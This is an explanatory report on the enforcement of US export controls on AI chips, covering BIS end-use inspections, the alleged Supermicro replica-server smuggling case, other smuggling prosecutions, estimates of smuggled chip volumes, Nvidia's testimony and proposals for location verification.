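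An export control officer, a BIS official posted to a US embassy or consulate, usually makes the visit. If no officer covers the country, BIS can send a Sentinel team of two special agents from the United States. The Senate Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations found in 2024 that a team usually completed 25 to 30 checks in a week, and that BIS could reach countries outside its officers' areas only every two or three years. Other Commerce Department staff make some visits. GAO, the audit agency of Congress, found in a review of firearms exports that BIS had no guidance to ensure that these staff were qualified and impartial.

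During the visit, the officer tries to establish whether the buyer is a genuine business, whether it received the goods, and whether it has since used them up or re-exported them. The officer collects evidence, writes a trip report and recommends one of three ratings.

| Rating | What it means | What should follow |
|---|---|---|
| Favorable | The end user has the goods and is following the rules | Nothing |
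| Unfavorable | There are signs of a violation, such as diversion | BIS puts the parties on a watch list and opens an investigative lead |
| Unverified | The officer could not complete the check | BIS puts the parties on the watch list and may nominate them for the Unverified List |

The watch list flags companies for closer screening when they apply for a license. It is less useful against a buyer like Company-1, whose purchases did not appear to need a license.

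A supervisor in the United States decides the final rating, often without seeing much of the evidence. The inspector general's staff reviewed 157 checks and found that 111 had no shipping records or other supporting evidence in BIS's case system. Specialists later produced documents for 79 of these, but for seven they could not find even the trip report. Some specialists had left out photographs when they sent a check to the supervisor. Photographs would be especially useful if the goods were replicas, since a colleague who knew the product might notice something the officer had missed.

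### Officers, checks and money

In December 2024, BIS had 11 export control officers, and the only one in Southeast Asia was in Singapore. It had 12 by June 2025, according to Axios' *BIS head defends budget hike request* (2025). In July 2026, Jeffrey Kessler, who runs BIS, put the number of enforcement officials overseas at 25 and asked Congress to pay for 65. Mondaq's *BIS Seeks Significant Funding Increase for FY 2027* describes the additional 40 as export control officers, so the 25 are probably officers too, although that figure may include unfilled positions.

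| Fiscal year (October to September) | Export enforcement funding | Officials overseas |
|---|---|---|
| 2025 | $87 million | 12 |
| 2026 | $122 million | 25 |
| 2027 (requested) | $301 million | 65 |

The 2025 funding figure comes from *Strengthening Export Control Enforcement* (Peters, 2026), testimony by the head of BIS's enforcement arm. The later figures come from *FY27 BIS Budget* (Kessler, 2026). The $510 million worth of servers that allegedly went to China in a few weeks of 2025 is more than four times BIS's 2026 funding for export enforcement.

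The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) completed 1,840 end-use checks in 73 countries in fiscal 2025, according to its *Annual Report to Congress*. All but 54 were post-shipment verifications. Export control officers carried out about 88% of the total, or roughly 1,620. They had done just over 1,400 the year before, according to the text of a House bill on Congress.wiki. With 12 officers, 1,620 checks a year is about 135 each, or two to three a week, on top of travelling, writing reports and dealing with foreign governments and companies. Export Compliance Daily's *House Bill Would Add Export Control Officers at BIS* (2025) reported that one officer often covers several countries and that dozens of countries have none.

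BIS's enforcement agents also have heavy caseloads. In 2025 they averaged 26 cases and 19 further leads each, according to the Bureau of Industry and Security's *BIS FY2026 Congressional Budget Submission* (2025). Kessler told Congress that the enforcement unit should be "orders of magnitude larger". Agency heads often make such claims when requesting funding, but the Senate subcommittee's Democratic staff had reached a similar conclusion under the previous administration.

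How many people BIS has lost is less clear. In a July 2026 letter published by the Senate Banking Committee (2026), Senator Elizabeth Warren wrote that the Commerce Department had lost roughly 20% of its staff. That figure covers the whole department, and Warren asked how many employees had left BIS. In its annual report, BIS described a "major ramp-up" in enforcement personnel during 2026.

### The inspection in December 2025

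The Justice Department describes the reuse of replicas from the August audit as an "attempt to pass" the inspection. AsiaOne reports that Sun allegedly made false statements to the Commerce officer during the visit, which suggests that he was there. The public accounts do not include what he said.

Prosecutors have not said whether the officer opened any boxes, what rating the visit received or whether the officer believed the servers were real. The charges do not depend on the answers, because a conspiracy to defraud the United States can be an agreement to obstruct the government's work by deceit, and such an agreement is a crime even if the deceit fails.

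BIS had asked Supermicro in August, before the officer's visit, to stop all shipments to Company-1, so the officer may have expected a fraud. An officer who recognized the replicas might also have had good reason to keep quiet and let Sun talk, because lying to a federal officer is a crime. But the officer may instead have believed Sun, and BIS may have learned about the replicas later from the surveillance recordings or from someone involved.

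The grand jury issued its indictment about three months after the visit, so if the replicas did fool the officer, they did not protect the scheme for long. Liaw's trial, due in March 2027, could settle whether the officer was fooled if the officer testifies.

### Are the checks easy to defeat?

The Next Web's *The dummy server and the chip war* compares US export controls to an honor system, because they rely almost entirely on what buyers declare and on every company in the chain complying. *Exposure of Major Chinese-Linked Chip Smuggling Operations Shows Limits of Industry Self-Policing* (2026), from the Washington think tank FDD, makes a related argument about sellers. A government inspection should guard against dishonest buyers and careless sellers.

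A government inspection is arguably a weak safeguard because checks are rare, buyers know about them in advance, and officers confirm that the goods are present but not that they work. Officers also identify machines by their labels, rely on records from the seller and the buyer, and see the site on only one day.

The Commerce Department Office of Inspector General's *Audit of the Bureau of Industry and Security’s Enforcement Efforts* (2026), which covers China and Hong Kong, has the best figures on how rare checks are. In fiscal 2024, BIS conducted 174 post-shipment verifications for about 1.8 million US exports, or roughly one for every 10,000. BIS also never carried out 23 of the 642 verifications it had approved over five years, and its management found out only because of the audit.

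BIS reasonably objects that comparing checks with all exports is misleading, since most exports are outside its jurisdiction and many, such as farm goods, pose little risk. AI servers are expensive and often sold in large orders, so BIS could concentrate on far fewer sales. BIS also notes that almost 20% of the checks related to Russia and Belarus ended in an unfavorable or unverified rating, which it considers a sign that the checks are effective.

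The inspector general was more critical of how BIS chose its targets. Most of the specialists interviewed did not know about or use the agency's own targeting guide. They searched millions of records largely by hand, which a senior BIS official compared to "finding a needle in a haystack". One specialist looked back 12 months for transactions, while another looked back as far as five years. Company-1 did get a visit, but by then it had bought about $2.5 billion worth of servers, so the timing of the check was a bigger problem in its case than the odds of getting one.

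Buyers almost certainly get notice of most inspections, because telling the government or the company is part of the procedure. Sun and Broker-1 could hardly have prepared for the inspection without knowing it was coming. Surprise visits would be difficult to arrange in countries where US officials need permission to enter a building. Smugglers' preparations can also leave evidence, as they allegedly did here on the warehouse cameras. Notice would not have helped Company-1 bring hundreds of tons of servers back from China, but it gave the group time to set up replicas, which would help only if the officer's examination was too superficial to detect them.

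Under BIS's rules, a favorable rating requires that the end user be using the item in full compliance with US rules. A server still in its box is not in use, so an officer who visits a storage warehouse can confirm only that it is there. Neither of the inspector general's audits describes officers switching equipment on. The May audit found that BIS had no detailed procedures covering the whole process, and the June audit lists a 2011 edition of the guide to conducting visits, which is more than a decade older than the controls on AI chips.

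An officer can still ask the buyer to open a box or connect a machine to power. If the buyer refuses and the officer cannot establish what happened to the goods, the officer should rate the check "unverified". Long storage is also suspicious, because AI servers lose value as newer chips come out. If a company urgently ordered hundreds of millions of dollars' worth of servers in the spring and they are still in boxes in December, it should have a good explanation.

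The evidence that officers rely on labels is mainly the alleged smugglers' relabeling, which shows what they expected the officer to check, but not what the officer did. Officers may have more than serial numbers to compare, since the paperwork that specialists request can include pictures of the product. Those pictures would help an officer who opened the case recognize an empty replica.

The premise about records seems weaker, because the government has its own export data and intelligence in addition to the invoices and other documents BIS requests from exporters. The Supermicro case allegedly involved false papers from Company-1 and from managers at the seller, but nobody has publicly accused the defendants of altering Supermicro's list of serial numbers. If they had controlled that list, they could have changed it instead of the stickers. The false records seem to have mattered more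 for getting the sales approved than for passing the inspection.

A visit shows only what is at a site that day. A Sentinel team that does 25 to 30 checks in a working week does five or six a day, which leaves little time for each site. A buyer that honestly passes a check on Monday can ship the servers to China on Tuesday. But a visit can uncover diversion that has already happened, because servers that left in May will still be missing in December. Company-1 allegedly had to stage the same deception twice, four months apart, and someone could have noticed each time.

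The argument therefore depends mostly on two of its premises: officers check that the machines are present but not that they work, and they go by the labels. If the officer in December had switched on the machines in a few randomly chosen boxes, the notice and the relabeling would not have helped Company-1 much.

### How many machines an officer would have to test

Suppose a share *p* of the servers in a warehouse are fake and an officer tests *n* of them at random. If the test exposes a fake with probability *s*, each server tested has a probability *ps* of revealing the fraud. The chance that all *n* tests miss it is about (1 − *ps*)^*n*, so the chance of detection is about 1 − (1 − *ps*)^*n*.

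The following figures are illustrative and do not describe the December inspection.

| Share of fakes (*p*) | Servers tested (*n*) | Chance that the test spots a fake (*s*) | Chance of detection |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 10 | 100% | 89% |
| 20% | 10 | 50% | 65% |
| 2% | 10 | 100% | 18% |
| 2% | 149 | 100% | 95% |
| Any | Any | 0% | 0% |

The last row assumes that the officer reads only labels and that every fake has the right number on its label. Even checking all 2,107 units that Sun allegedly counted in August would not tell the officer whether any were real.

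With a reliable test, testing ten servers will catch a large fraud most of the time. But if only one server in 50 is fake, the officer needs to test about 149 to have a 95% chance of finding one, which is unrealistic for someone with several other sites to visit that day. A buyer that diverts a few of its servers is therefore much less likely to be caught by this kind of check than one that diverts nearly all of them.

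Company-1 was allegedly close to the other extreme, where every machine in the warehouse is a replica. In that case, even a test that spots only one fake in five would have an 89% chance of catching at least one if inspectors tested ten machines.

The formula may be too optimistic because it assumes that each test is an independent chance to spot a fake. Replicas from the same workshop probably look alike, so an officer who is fooled by one is likely to be fooled by the rest. Suppose half the officers can recognize a replica and the other half never do. With 20% fakes and ten tests, the chance of detection is then about 45%, instead of 65%. More tests would not raise it above 50%, but better training or a test that does not depend on the officer's visual judgment could.

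### How the scheme came to light

BIS did stop the shipments in August 2025, and prosecutors obtained an indictment of the people allegedly responsible seven months later. BIS cases can move much more slowly. The Commerce Department Office of Inspector General noted that they generally take four to five years to investigate and close, though an indictment comes before a case is closed.

The response looks slower when measured from the start of the alleged conspiracy, which had lasted almost two and a half years when prosecutors filed charges. The $510 million worth of servers left before BIS intervened, and the indictment did not bring them back. A prosecution may deter other smugglers, but an inspection can keep the servers out of China only if it happens early.

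The authorities have not explained how they discovered the scheme. Supermicro's compliance team had questioned Company-1's rapid growth in 2024, so Supermicro may have shared its concerns with BIS. BIS could also have noticed the orders in its export data, or received intelligence or a tip from someone involved. BIS asked Supermicro to stop shipping only days after the August audit. The audit might have raised concerns outside the company, but the timing could be a coincidence.

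BIS says it led the investigation jointly with another agency. The Justice Department credits BIS and the FBI, including the FBI's counterintelligence staff in New York. Investigators obtained the group's encrypted messages and the warehouse recordings, but prosecutors have not said when or from whom.

The December inspection probably did not start the investigation, since BIS had been worried enough to stop the shipments four months earlier. When the Commerce Department Office of Inspector General concluded that BIS was not doing enough to enforce export controls on China, BIS replied that end-use checks were only one part of its enforcement work. The Supermicro case fits that reply, because other parts of that work seem to have exposed the scheme, and the inspection may have mainly added evidence. A smuggler who passed an inspection without attracting any other attention would not appear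 in an indictment.

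## How common these methods are

Only one public case, the one against Liaw, Chang and Sun, involves dummy servers and relabeled replicas. Most of the other people charged with smuggling AI chips allegedly lied about who was buying and sent the goods through a third country. The table covers eight cases that prosecutors in the United States, Singapore and Taiwan brought between February 2025 and October 2026.

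| Date | Case | Hardware | Route | Concealment alleged | Last known position |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Feb. 2025 | Singapore fraud case | Servers worth $390 million | Singapore, Malaysia | Shell company as end user | Charges, April 2026 |
| Aug. 2025 | ALX Solutions, Los Angeles | At least 21 shipments | Singapore, Malaysia | Front company | Charges, April 2026 |
| Nov. 2025 | Janford Realtor, Florida | 400 A100s; later shipments stopped | Malaysia, Thailand | Front company | Charges, April 2026 |
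| Dec. 2025 | Operation Gatekeeper | H100s and H200s worth $160 million, including failed exports | US warehouses, Canada, Hong Kong | Straw buyers, false papers, false product name | One man and his company pleaded guilty; two men deny the charges |
| March 2026 | Supermicro, New York | $2.5 billion bought; at least $510 million sent to China | Taiwan, Southeast Asia | Front company, false papers, unmarked boxes, dummy servers, moved labels | Sun pleaded guilty; Liaw denies the charges; Chang has not appeared |
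| March 2026 | Zheng, Kelly and English | 750 servers worth $170 million, ordered | Thailand | Front companies, false papers | Charges, April 2026 |
| Aug. 2026 | Taiwan B300 case | 130 servers, 74 of which reached China | Indonesia, Japan, Hong Kong, direct | False site check, forged papers | Eight people indicted over the exports |
| Oct. 2026 | EarthMade Computer, California | Servers worth over $300 million | Malaysia, Singapore | False end users and destinations | Owner arrested |

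### Four cases without replicas

The Florida case is small. Prosecutors say four people used a Tampa real estate company as a front to send 400 A100s to China. Alperovitch told the House committee that the defendants received nearly $4 million in wire transfers from China to fund the operation. A real estate company has no obvious use for AI chips, so a seller that compared the order with the buyer's business should have had questions. But 400 chips would fill only about 50 servers, and Alperovitch's account mentions no audit or inspection, so the group may never have needed any equipment to show an inspector.

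Stanley Yi Zheng, Matthew Kelly and Tommy Shad English allegedly tried to buy on a much larger scale. According to MCAC's *Chinese National and Two U.S. Citizens Charged with Conspiring to Smuggle*, a Maryland state agency's notice of the charges, they approached a California hardware company and planned to ship the goods to China through Thailand. The 750 servers they allegedly ordered would have cost about $227,000 each. This case involved the faked company details and the Thai end-user certification. The deal fell through, so no check after delivery ever tested the alleged deception.

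In the California case, the defendant is Greg Lui, who owns EarthMade Computer, a reseller near Los Angeles. A grand jury indicted him on 29 September 2026, and agents arrested him two days later. According to prosecutors quoted in the Department of Justice's *California Man Arrested for Smuggling More Than $300 Million in Export-Controlled Computer* (2026), he used false paperwork and shipments through third countries. In one transaction described in the indictment, Lui allegedly ordered 27 servers for about $7.6 million and had them shipped from Los Angeles to Kuala Lumpur (Kovar, *Feds Arrest Solution Provider Owner In Alleged $300M GPU Server Smuggling Scheme*, 2026). At that price, the alleged $300 million would buy about 1,070 servers.

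Two Malaysian shipping companies paid EarthMade more than $176 million between January and October 2024. Freight companies do not normally pay for the cargo, so the payments were a warning sign, but mainly to EarthMade's bank. EarthMade's supplier may have seen only an American company buying American goods, a sale that needs no export license. A co-conspirator later told a Malaysian official that the 27 servers had gone to a buyer in China.

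An FBI official said Lui had allegedly sold to the Chinese government, but Kovar's account of the indictment mentions only a China-based buyer. Lui faces charges of conspiring to violate export control law, smuggling and conspiring to launder money.

In Singapore, prosecutors charged three men with fraud in February 2025 over servers that went on to Malaysia. The men allegedly lied to the suppliers about who would use the servers. Prosecutors don't have to prove that the servers reached China, which makes such a case easier to bring but less useful as evidence of smuggling. The research group Epoch AI lists two sets of allegations that together match the $390 million. One links about 10,000 H100s worth $250 million to a company called Aperia, and the other links about 5,600 worth $140 million to a man named Li Ming. Both come to $25,000 a chip, so Epoch AI probably calculated the number of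 chips from the dollar amounts.

### Which methods recur

All eight cases involve some form of false buyer or end user and an intermediate stop for the goods. Prosecutors describe false documents in at least five. These methods go together because a company posing as the buyer needs documents to support its story and an address outside China to receive the goods first.

The other methods rarely appear in the charges. Prosecutors have alleged a false product name only in Operation Gatekeeper, and they have alleged unmarked boxes, replicas and transferred serial-number labels only in the Supermicro case. Taiwanese news reports describe a fake machine room in the Taiwan case, which is the closest parallel to the staged warehouses.

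Five of the cases have a published dollar figure for the whole scheme, totaling about $3.5 billion. The Supermicro case accounts for about 70% of that, or about a third of the smaller total if only the $510 million is counted. A method used in only one case could therefore have concealed a large share of the hardware by value, although the replicas in Company-1's warehouses covered only part of what it had bought.

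Size may also explain the need for replicas. A group that buys a few dozen servers from a reseller may never face an audit, but a customer that spends hundreds of millions of dollars probably will. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) cites a press report about a broker called William, whose $120 million order for a Chinese appliance company was so large that Nvidia staff had to inspect the site. It is not clear how the buyers handled that visit, but inspections are evidently a problem for other large smugglers too.

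Interviews with people in the trade suggest that false product names are more common than the charges imply. *Countering AI Chip Smuggling Has Become a National Security Priority* (2025), from the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, summarizes reporting by six news outlets. Most of the Chinese sellers interviewed confirmed using overseas shell companies and simple tricks such as relabeling shipments as tea or toys. Interviews can reveal the methods of sellers who were never caught, but sellers who talk to reporters may not be typical either.

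### The schemes nobody catches

The eight cases cannot show how often replicas or moved labels succeed, because prosecutors can charge only the schemes they find. If every visitor believes the replicas are the real servers and nobody reveals the scheme, the seller's records will still list the buyer as a legitimate customer.

The charges are also a poor guide to how often smugglers use each method, because nobody knows what share of the groups using each one gets caught. Suppose 100 groups rely on false papers alone and another 100 also build replicas. If investigators catch 40 of the first group and 10 of the second, the courts will see four paper-only cases for every replica case, even though the two kinds of group are equally common. But building replicas takes warehouses, crews and forklifts, which leaves witnesses and recordings. If that makes those groups easier to catch, replicas are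 less common than the charges suggest.

Delays in bringing charges also make case counts incomplete. Lui's alleged smuggling took place in 2023 and 2024, but the charges came in the autumn of 2026. A count made that summer would have missed more than $300 million worth of servers. Some methods in use today probably won't become public until 2028, if they do at all.

Checks on a random sample of sales would give a better estimate of how common these methods are, because they would also cover buyers nobody suspects. BIS chooses its end-use checks by risk, which is sensible for catching smugglers but does not produce a rate for all buyers.

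### How many chips

At the time of the April 2026 hearing, Moolenaar estimated that China had smuggled out tens of thousands and possibly hundreds of thousands of chips, according to *Chinese Intellectual Property Theft Zeroes In on AI and Advanced Chips*, an article from AMAC, a conservative group for older Americans. The article does not give his source, but the range closely matches the one CNAS published in June 2025.

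In October 2023, CNAS forecast that smugglers could move thousands to tens of thousands of chips a year if they tried. It based this estimate on possible routes and on how much enforcement BIS could manage.

The 2025 study estimated that 10,000 to several hundred thousand chips reached China in 2024, with a median of about 140,000. It used a Monte Carlo simulation, which repeatedly draws a random value for each uncertain quantity and calculates a total. CNAS modeled two routes. In one, shell companies buy small quantities from resellers and re-export them. In the other, smugglers set up real cloud companies as fronts, buy large quantities directly from server or chip makers, and re-export a portion.

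CNAS searched three Chinese online marketplaces and found 132 listings for controlled chips. Where sellers gave their stock, server listings averaged around 1,200 GPUs and card listings 400. That implied a total of about 100,000 H100s in December 2024. CNAS called the data patchy and likely unreliable. Sellers can exaggerate, and several brokers may advertise the same machines.

Later estimates measure computing power as well as the number of chips. *How Much Compute Does China Have?*, from ChinaTalk, a newsletter on Chinese technology, explains the usual unit, the H100-equivalent, which is a chip's peak number of 8-bit operations per second divided by the H100's. A B200 therefore counts for more than one and an A100 for less. The unit doesn't account for memory and software, which also affect how useful a chip is.

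| Estimate | Period | Median | 90% range | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CNAS | 2024 | About 140,000 chips | 20,000 to 800,000 | Simulation of two smuggling routes |
| ChinaTalk | Through 2025 | 452,000 H100-equivalents | 194,000 to 1.3 million | CNAS's 2024 estimate, projected forward |
| Epoch AI | Through 2025 | 660,000 H100-equivalents | 290,000 to 1.6 million | Known allegations and the resale market |

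Epoch AI's estimate, from April 2026, is the newest of the three. It corresponds to about 466,000 actual chips, fewer than its total in H100 equivalents, because many of the chips smuggled in 2025 were faster than an H100. Epoch AI made the estimate in two ways and combined the results.

The first way starts with chips leaving the legal trade. Epoch AI added up the public allegations from 2024 and 2025 and got about 282,000 H100-equivalents. It assumed that about 80% of what they alleged was accurate and that they covered about a quarter of all smuggling. It also allowed for some of the chips never reaching China.

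A simplified calculation suggests that the detection rate, the share of smuggling that is detected, can alone account for nearly all of the spread in Epoch AI's estimate. Epoch AI let the Supermicro figure vary between half and all of the $2.5 billion, and the figure for Megaspeed, the Singapore cloud company, between zero and the 50,000 chips that seem to be missing from its data centers. Taking the middle of both ranges reduces the 282,000 to about 191,000, and applying the 80% accuracy rate reduces it to about 153,000. If the detection rate is 25%, the real total is about 610,000. At 10% the total is 1.5 million, and at 80% it is about 190,000. Epoch AI's full simulation gave a median of 530,000 and a similar range, from 180,000 to 1.6 million.

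Epoch AI couldn't directly measure how often chip smuggling is detected, so its central estimate drew on detection rates for tax evasion (25%) and corporate fraud (33%), which may not be comparable. It argued that the rate for chip smuggling should be higher than for some other illicit trades, because investigators who catch a repeat smuggler often discover earlier shipments too.

Supermicro's sales to Company-1 and Megaspeed's missing chips make up about 89% of the list of allegations. No jury has heard the Supermicro case, and prosecutors have not charged Megaspeed. The Supermicro indictment gives some support for a high figure. In a passage that Epoch AI quotes, prosecutors say "most of the servers" Company-1 ordered at the defendants' direction went to China. If those servers also made up most of the orders' value, more than $1.25 billion worth went to China, well above the $510 million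 prosecutors have specified.

The second estimate is based on sales in China, where selling these chips is legal. Epoch AI multiplied the number of dealers by the number of chips each one sells. Reporters for The Wall Street Journal and The New York Times had each found between 70 and 100 sellers in 2024. For that year, Epoch AI used a range of 38 to 150 dealers and assumed that most sold between about 200 and 12,000 chips a year. It then added a share for chips that buyers obtain without a dealer. The median estimate was 700,000 H100-equivalents, with a range from 230,000 to 2.3 million.

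The agreement between the two results is mildly reassuring, but their ranges are so wide that they would probably have overlapped anyway. The three organizations' estimates are also not independent, because ChinaTalk started from CNAS's figure and Epoch AI took its dealer numbers and most of its sales volumes from CNAS. If CNAS misjudged how much a typical dealer sells, all three estimates are probably wrong in the same direction.

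The Lui case was not on Epoch AI's list because the charges came five months later. About 1,070 servers with eight H100s each would add some 8,500 chips, or 3% of the alleged total. One such case is consistent with almost any detection rate, but several more would suggest that the rate is low.

### Smuggled chips and lawful sales

Through 2025, China probably got more Nvidia computing power from smuggling than from lawful sales of the H20, a weaker chip that Nvidia designed to comply with the controls. Epoch AI estimates that China imported around 220,000 H100-equivalents of H20s between the chip's introduction in 2024 and the license requirement of April 2025. Its median estimate for smuggling is three times that, or about a third of all the AI computing power in China. Even the low end of its range for smuggling is slightly above the H20 figure.

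The new license policy has changed the comparison. In November 2026, the House Foreign Affairs Committee's *Chairman Brian Mast Exercises Legislative Authority to Publicly Release AI Chip License* (2026) disclosed that companies had asked to sell 3.4 million AI chips to China and that BIS had approved more than 879,000. Inquisitr's *House panel details 879,868 approved Nvidia and AMD chips for China* (2026) reports that 150,000 of the approved chips were for Tencent and 75,000 for Alibaba. BIS granted the approvals from December 2025 through May 2026, according to EconoTimes' *U.S. Records Show Approvals for More Than 879,000 AI Chips for China* (2026).

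In six months, BIS approved almost twice as many chips as Epoch AI thinks smugglers moved in two years. But the records list the approvals as "Approved, not shipped", and it is unclear how many of the chips reached China. The smuggling estimates are meant to count chips that arrived.

The licenses may reduce smuggling of the H200, since a buyer that can get one lawfully has less reason to pay a smuggler. They don't cover the B200, which is too powerful for the new policy. By 2025 the B200 was the most sought-after model on the Chinese gray market, according to Financial Times reporting that Epoch AI cites. The committee said that some of Nvidia's license applications relied on companies that might be smuggling fronts, so the lawful and unlawful trades may overlap.

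### What Nvidia said

In May 2025 Nvidia said there was "no evidence" of diversion. Singapore had charged the three men over $390 million worth of servers three months earlier, although those charges did not establish that the servers had reached China. Also that May, the AI company Anthropic argued for tighter controls by citing two smuggling stories, one about 70 graphics cards packed with live lobsters and the other about a woman with processors under a fake pregnant belly. Nvidia called these "tall tales", according to TechSpot's *Jensen Huang finally admits Nvidia chips were smuggled into China* (2026). Nvidia was right that large, heavy servers are hard to hide that way, but smugglers allegedly sent them as ordinary freight.

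In December 2025 Nvidia called reports of smuggling schemes "far-fetched", according to Gizmodo's *Super Micro Co-Founder Charged With Smuggling $2.5 Billion of AI Tech*. Hsu had pleaded guilty in Operation Gatekeeper two months earlier, and Sun and Broker-1 allegedly relabeled the replicas that December. When the Supermicro charges became public in March 2026, Nvidia no longer disputed that diversion happened. It told Gizmodo that diversion was "a losing proposition", because Nvidia does not service diverted machines, and that enforcement was "rigorous and effective".

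Congress called Nvidia chief executive Jensen Huang to testify after reports about Megaspeed and his relationship with Alice Huang, a former executive there. On 1 December 2026, he told two House committees in a closed interview that, to the best of his knowledge, Megaspeed had not diverted chips. By the end of the day he had admitted under oath that some Nvidia chips had gone to China, according to Gregory Meeks, a senior Democrat quoted in *‘Troubling and potentially telling’* (Gioino, 2026). Two days later he told the Senate Banking Committee in public that he believed "computers are being smuggled with our chips in it".

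Huang did not give a number, so his admission adds little to the estimates, but it ends the dispute between Nvidia and its critics over whether large-scale smuggling is real.

Huang argued that Nvidia is too far from the final sale to prevent smuggling. The Straits Times' *Nvidia chief Jensen Huang acknowledges chip smuggling in bruising Senate grilling* (2026) reports that he called the supply chain "very complicated". Nvidia sells chips to computer makers, which combine them with other companies' parts and sell the machines to data centers and cloud companies. When Senator Andy Kim asked about companies that rent out computing power, Huang answered that the final users were "not my customers", according to Mollman and Feldman (2026), in *Jensen Huang hearing*. He also said he believed Nvidia had never sold restricted chips to a customer it thought was diverting them.

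Senators from both parties rejected this. Elizabeth Warren said in her opening statement that Huang had "repeatedly lied to the American people" (Hendrix, *Transcript of Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Testimony Before the Senate Banking Committee*, 2026). When she later pressed him on the "no evidence" statements, he replied, "It was not a lie," and said he believed that Megaspeed had not diverted chips. That was a narrower claim than his earlier statements, which had not been limited to Megaspeed. Catherine Cortez Masto said she could not tell whether his ignorance was "willful blindness or just plain incompetence" (NPR, *What we learned from Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Senate testimony*, 2026). Pete Ricketts told him, "I don't believe a single word that you say."

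The supply-chain defense fits the Supermicro case reasonably well, since Supermicro sold the servers and its managers allegedly helped deceive its compliance team. It fits Megaspeed less well, since Epoch AI notes reporting that Nvidia supplied Megaspeed directly, and Nvidia staff visited its data centers. Huang testified that Nvidia became suspicious when its staff "got the impression" that Megaspeed wanted to keep them away from some boxed servers (Mollman, 2026, *Jensen Huang meets Senate scrutiny over AI and national security*).

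Nobody has publicly established what was in those boxes. They could have held real servers, and Megaspeed could have had some other reason to keep the boxes closed. But a buyer that can refuse to open a box does not need a convincing replica. Nvidia responded by ending sales to Megaspeed in June 2025, six months before it called smuggling reports far-fetched, so it had some power over a customer's purchases. A Justice Department official told Newsweek on the day of the Senate hearing that the department had no evidence of wrongdoing by Huang or Nvidia.

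## Checks that do not depend on labels or staged visits

The August audit and the December inspection in the Supermicro case both concerned boxes in warehouses that Company-1 rented. Several newer checks would rely less on such visits or make them harder to stage. The most discussed is location verification, in which a chip provides evidence of roughly where it is. Congress may soon require something like it. In November 2026 the Commerce Department also began requiring licenses for many Southeast Asian sales that previously did not need them.

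### Timing a chip's reply

*Chip Wall*, a law journal note (Shao, 2026), sorts location methods into three groups. In asset-reported methods, a device reports its own position, as a phone does. Topology-based methods infer the position from the device's place in a network, and delay-based methods measure how long the device takes to reply.

Satellite positioning works badly for AI chips. GPS signals often can't get through the walls of a data center, and they are not secure enough against forgery, according to AI Frontiers' *Can “Location Verification” Stop AI Chip Smuggling?* Most current proposals therefore use the delay-based method, also called ping-based location verification. It has four steps:

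1. A trusted "landmark" server in a known place sends the chip a random number and starts a timer.
2. The chip signs the number with its secret key and sends back the signature.
3. The server stops the timer when the reply arrives, then checks the signature to confirm which chip replied.
4. Software converts the elapsed time into a maximum distance.

The signature is the same kind of electronic identity that an auditor could test in a warehouse. An ordinary computer in Malaysia could not produce the signature, and forwarding the challenge to a chip in China would add to the delay.

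The distance follows from the speed of light, which is about 200 km per millisecond in optical fiber. If a reply takes 10 milliseconds, the signal has traveled at most 2,000 km there and back, so the chip is within about 1,000 km of the server. In general, the limit in kilometers is 100 times the round trip in milliseconds. The chip is usually much closer than the limit, because cables don't run in straight lines and network equipment adds delay.

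Suppose the landmark server is in Singapore and the chip should be in Johor, just across the border. A reply within 10 milliseconds rules out mainland China, because even Hainan, the nearest Chinese province, is almost 2,000 km away. A chip in Shenzhen, about 2,600 km from Singapore, would need at least 26 milliseconds.

The same 10-millisecond reply would be less useful in Bangkok, because the southern tip of Yunnan province is only about 800 km away, which leaves a small part of China within range. A reply within 5 milliseconds would exclude that area. Using several landmark servers also narrows down the chip's possible location, since it has to be within range of all of them.

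The chip needs no GPS receiver or radio for a location check, because the server's ordinary network connection can carry the messages. Alperovitch, who has proposed a location method of his own, told the April hearing that chip designers could easily add such checks. He described them as a tool for investigators. They could show an exporter, and perhaps BIS, which sales to look into, but they would not stop a chip from working in China.

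### When a chip replies slowly or not at all

A fast reply is good evidence that a chip is not in China, but a slow one proves very little. If a busy network delays the reply from Johor to 40 milliseconds, the chip could be anywhere within 4,000 km of Singapore, which includes Shenzhen and Shanghai. The seller would have to repeat the test or use a server closer to the chip.

A missing reply is also ambiguous. The chip may be in China, but it may also be broken, switched off or in a box waiting for a building to open. Some customers keep their data centers off the internet for security. The owner could also tamper with the chip, since they have physical control of it for years.

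Even so, missing replies would have been a serious problem for Company-1. A replica has no secret key, so it cannot sign anything, whatever label is on it. The 2,107 units that Sun allegedly counted in August 2025 could have passed as real servers in storage, but only as long as Supermicro accepted that none had ever been switched on.

A deadline would make the check much stronger. Suppose Supermicro had required every server to reply from the declared site within 90 days of delivery. Company-1 had bought almost $100 million worth of servers by June 2024, so replies from all of them would have been due by the end of September, before the compliance team's first audit. If the servers had gone to China, Supermicro could have noticed before selling Company-1 the other $2.4 billion worth.

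An honest cloud company might miss the same deadline because its building was late. The seller could give it more time but hold the next order until the first machines replied. The honest company would lose some growth, a real drawback when chips are scarce, but a front company could not buy more without producing servers it no longer had.

Location verification is less useful against the other deceptions. A false product name, like the one in Operation Gatekeeper, is meant to deceive customs officers, and a boxed chip can't respond to a location check in transit. The check could only reveal afterward that the chip had not reached its declared destination. It would also have missed the 400 A100s in the Florida case, since Nvidia introduced its signed identities with the H100. It can't establish who is using a chip either, so a server in Malaysia that a Malaysian company rents to a client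 in Beijing would pass.

### Nvidia's optional software

In December 2025 Nvidia announced Fleet Intelligence, which customers can use to monitor their chips across several data centers. Nvidia confirmed to Reuters that the data could indicate which country a chip is in, but would not discuss whether the tool could prevent smuggling. This account comes from Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026), which summarizes reporting by MIT Technology Review.

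The software is optional, and a buyer that has sent its servers to China has a reason not to install it. The customers that do use it are therefore mostly those least likely to have sent servers there.

This check could still help if sellers required it for large orders. A buyer's refusal would then be a reason to visit it. As of mid-November 2026, Nvidia had not set such a requirement or even publicly confirmed that it could carry out the location checks Congress was considering.

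### The Chip Security Act

Bill Huizenga, a Michigan Republican, introduced the Chip Security Act in the House in May 2025. The original version would have required location verification for exported AI chips within 180 days. One argument for it, in Office of Rep. Huizenga's *Chip Security Act* (2025), was that better detection of smuggling could let the United States relax other controls and send larger shipments to more partner countries.

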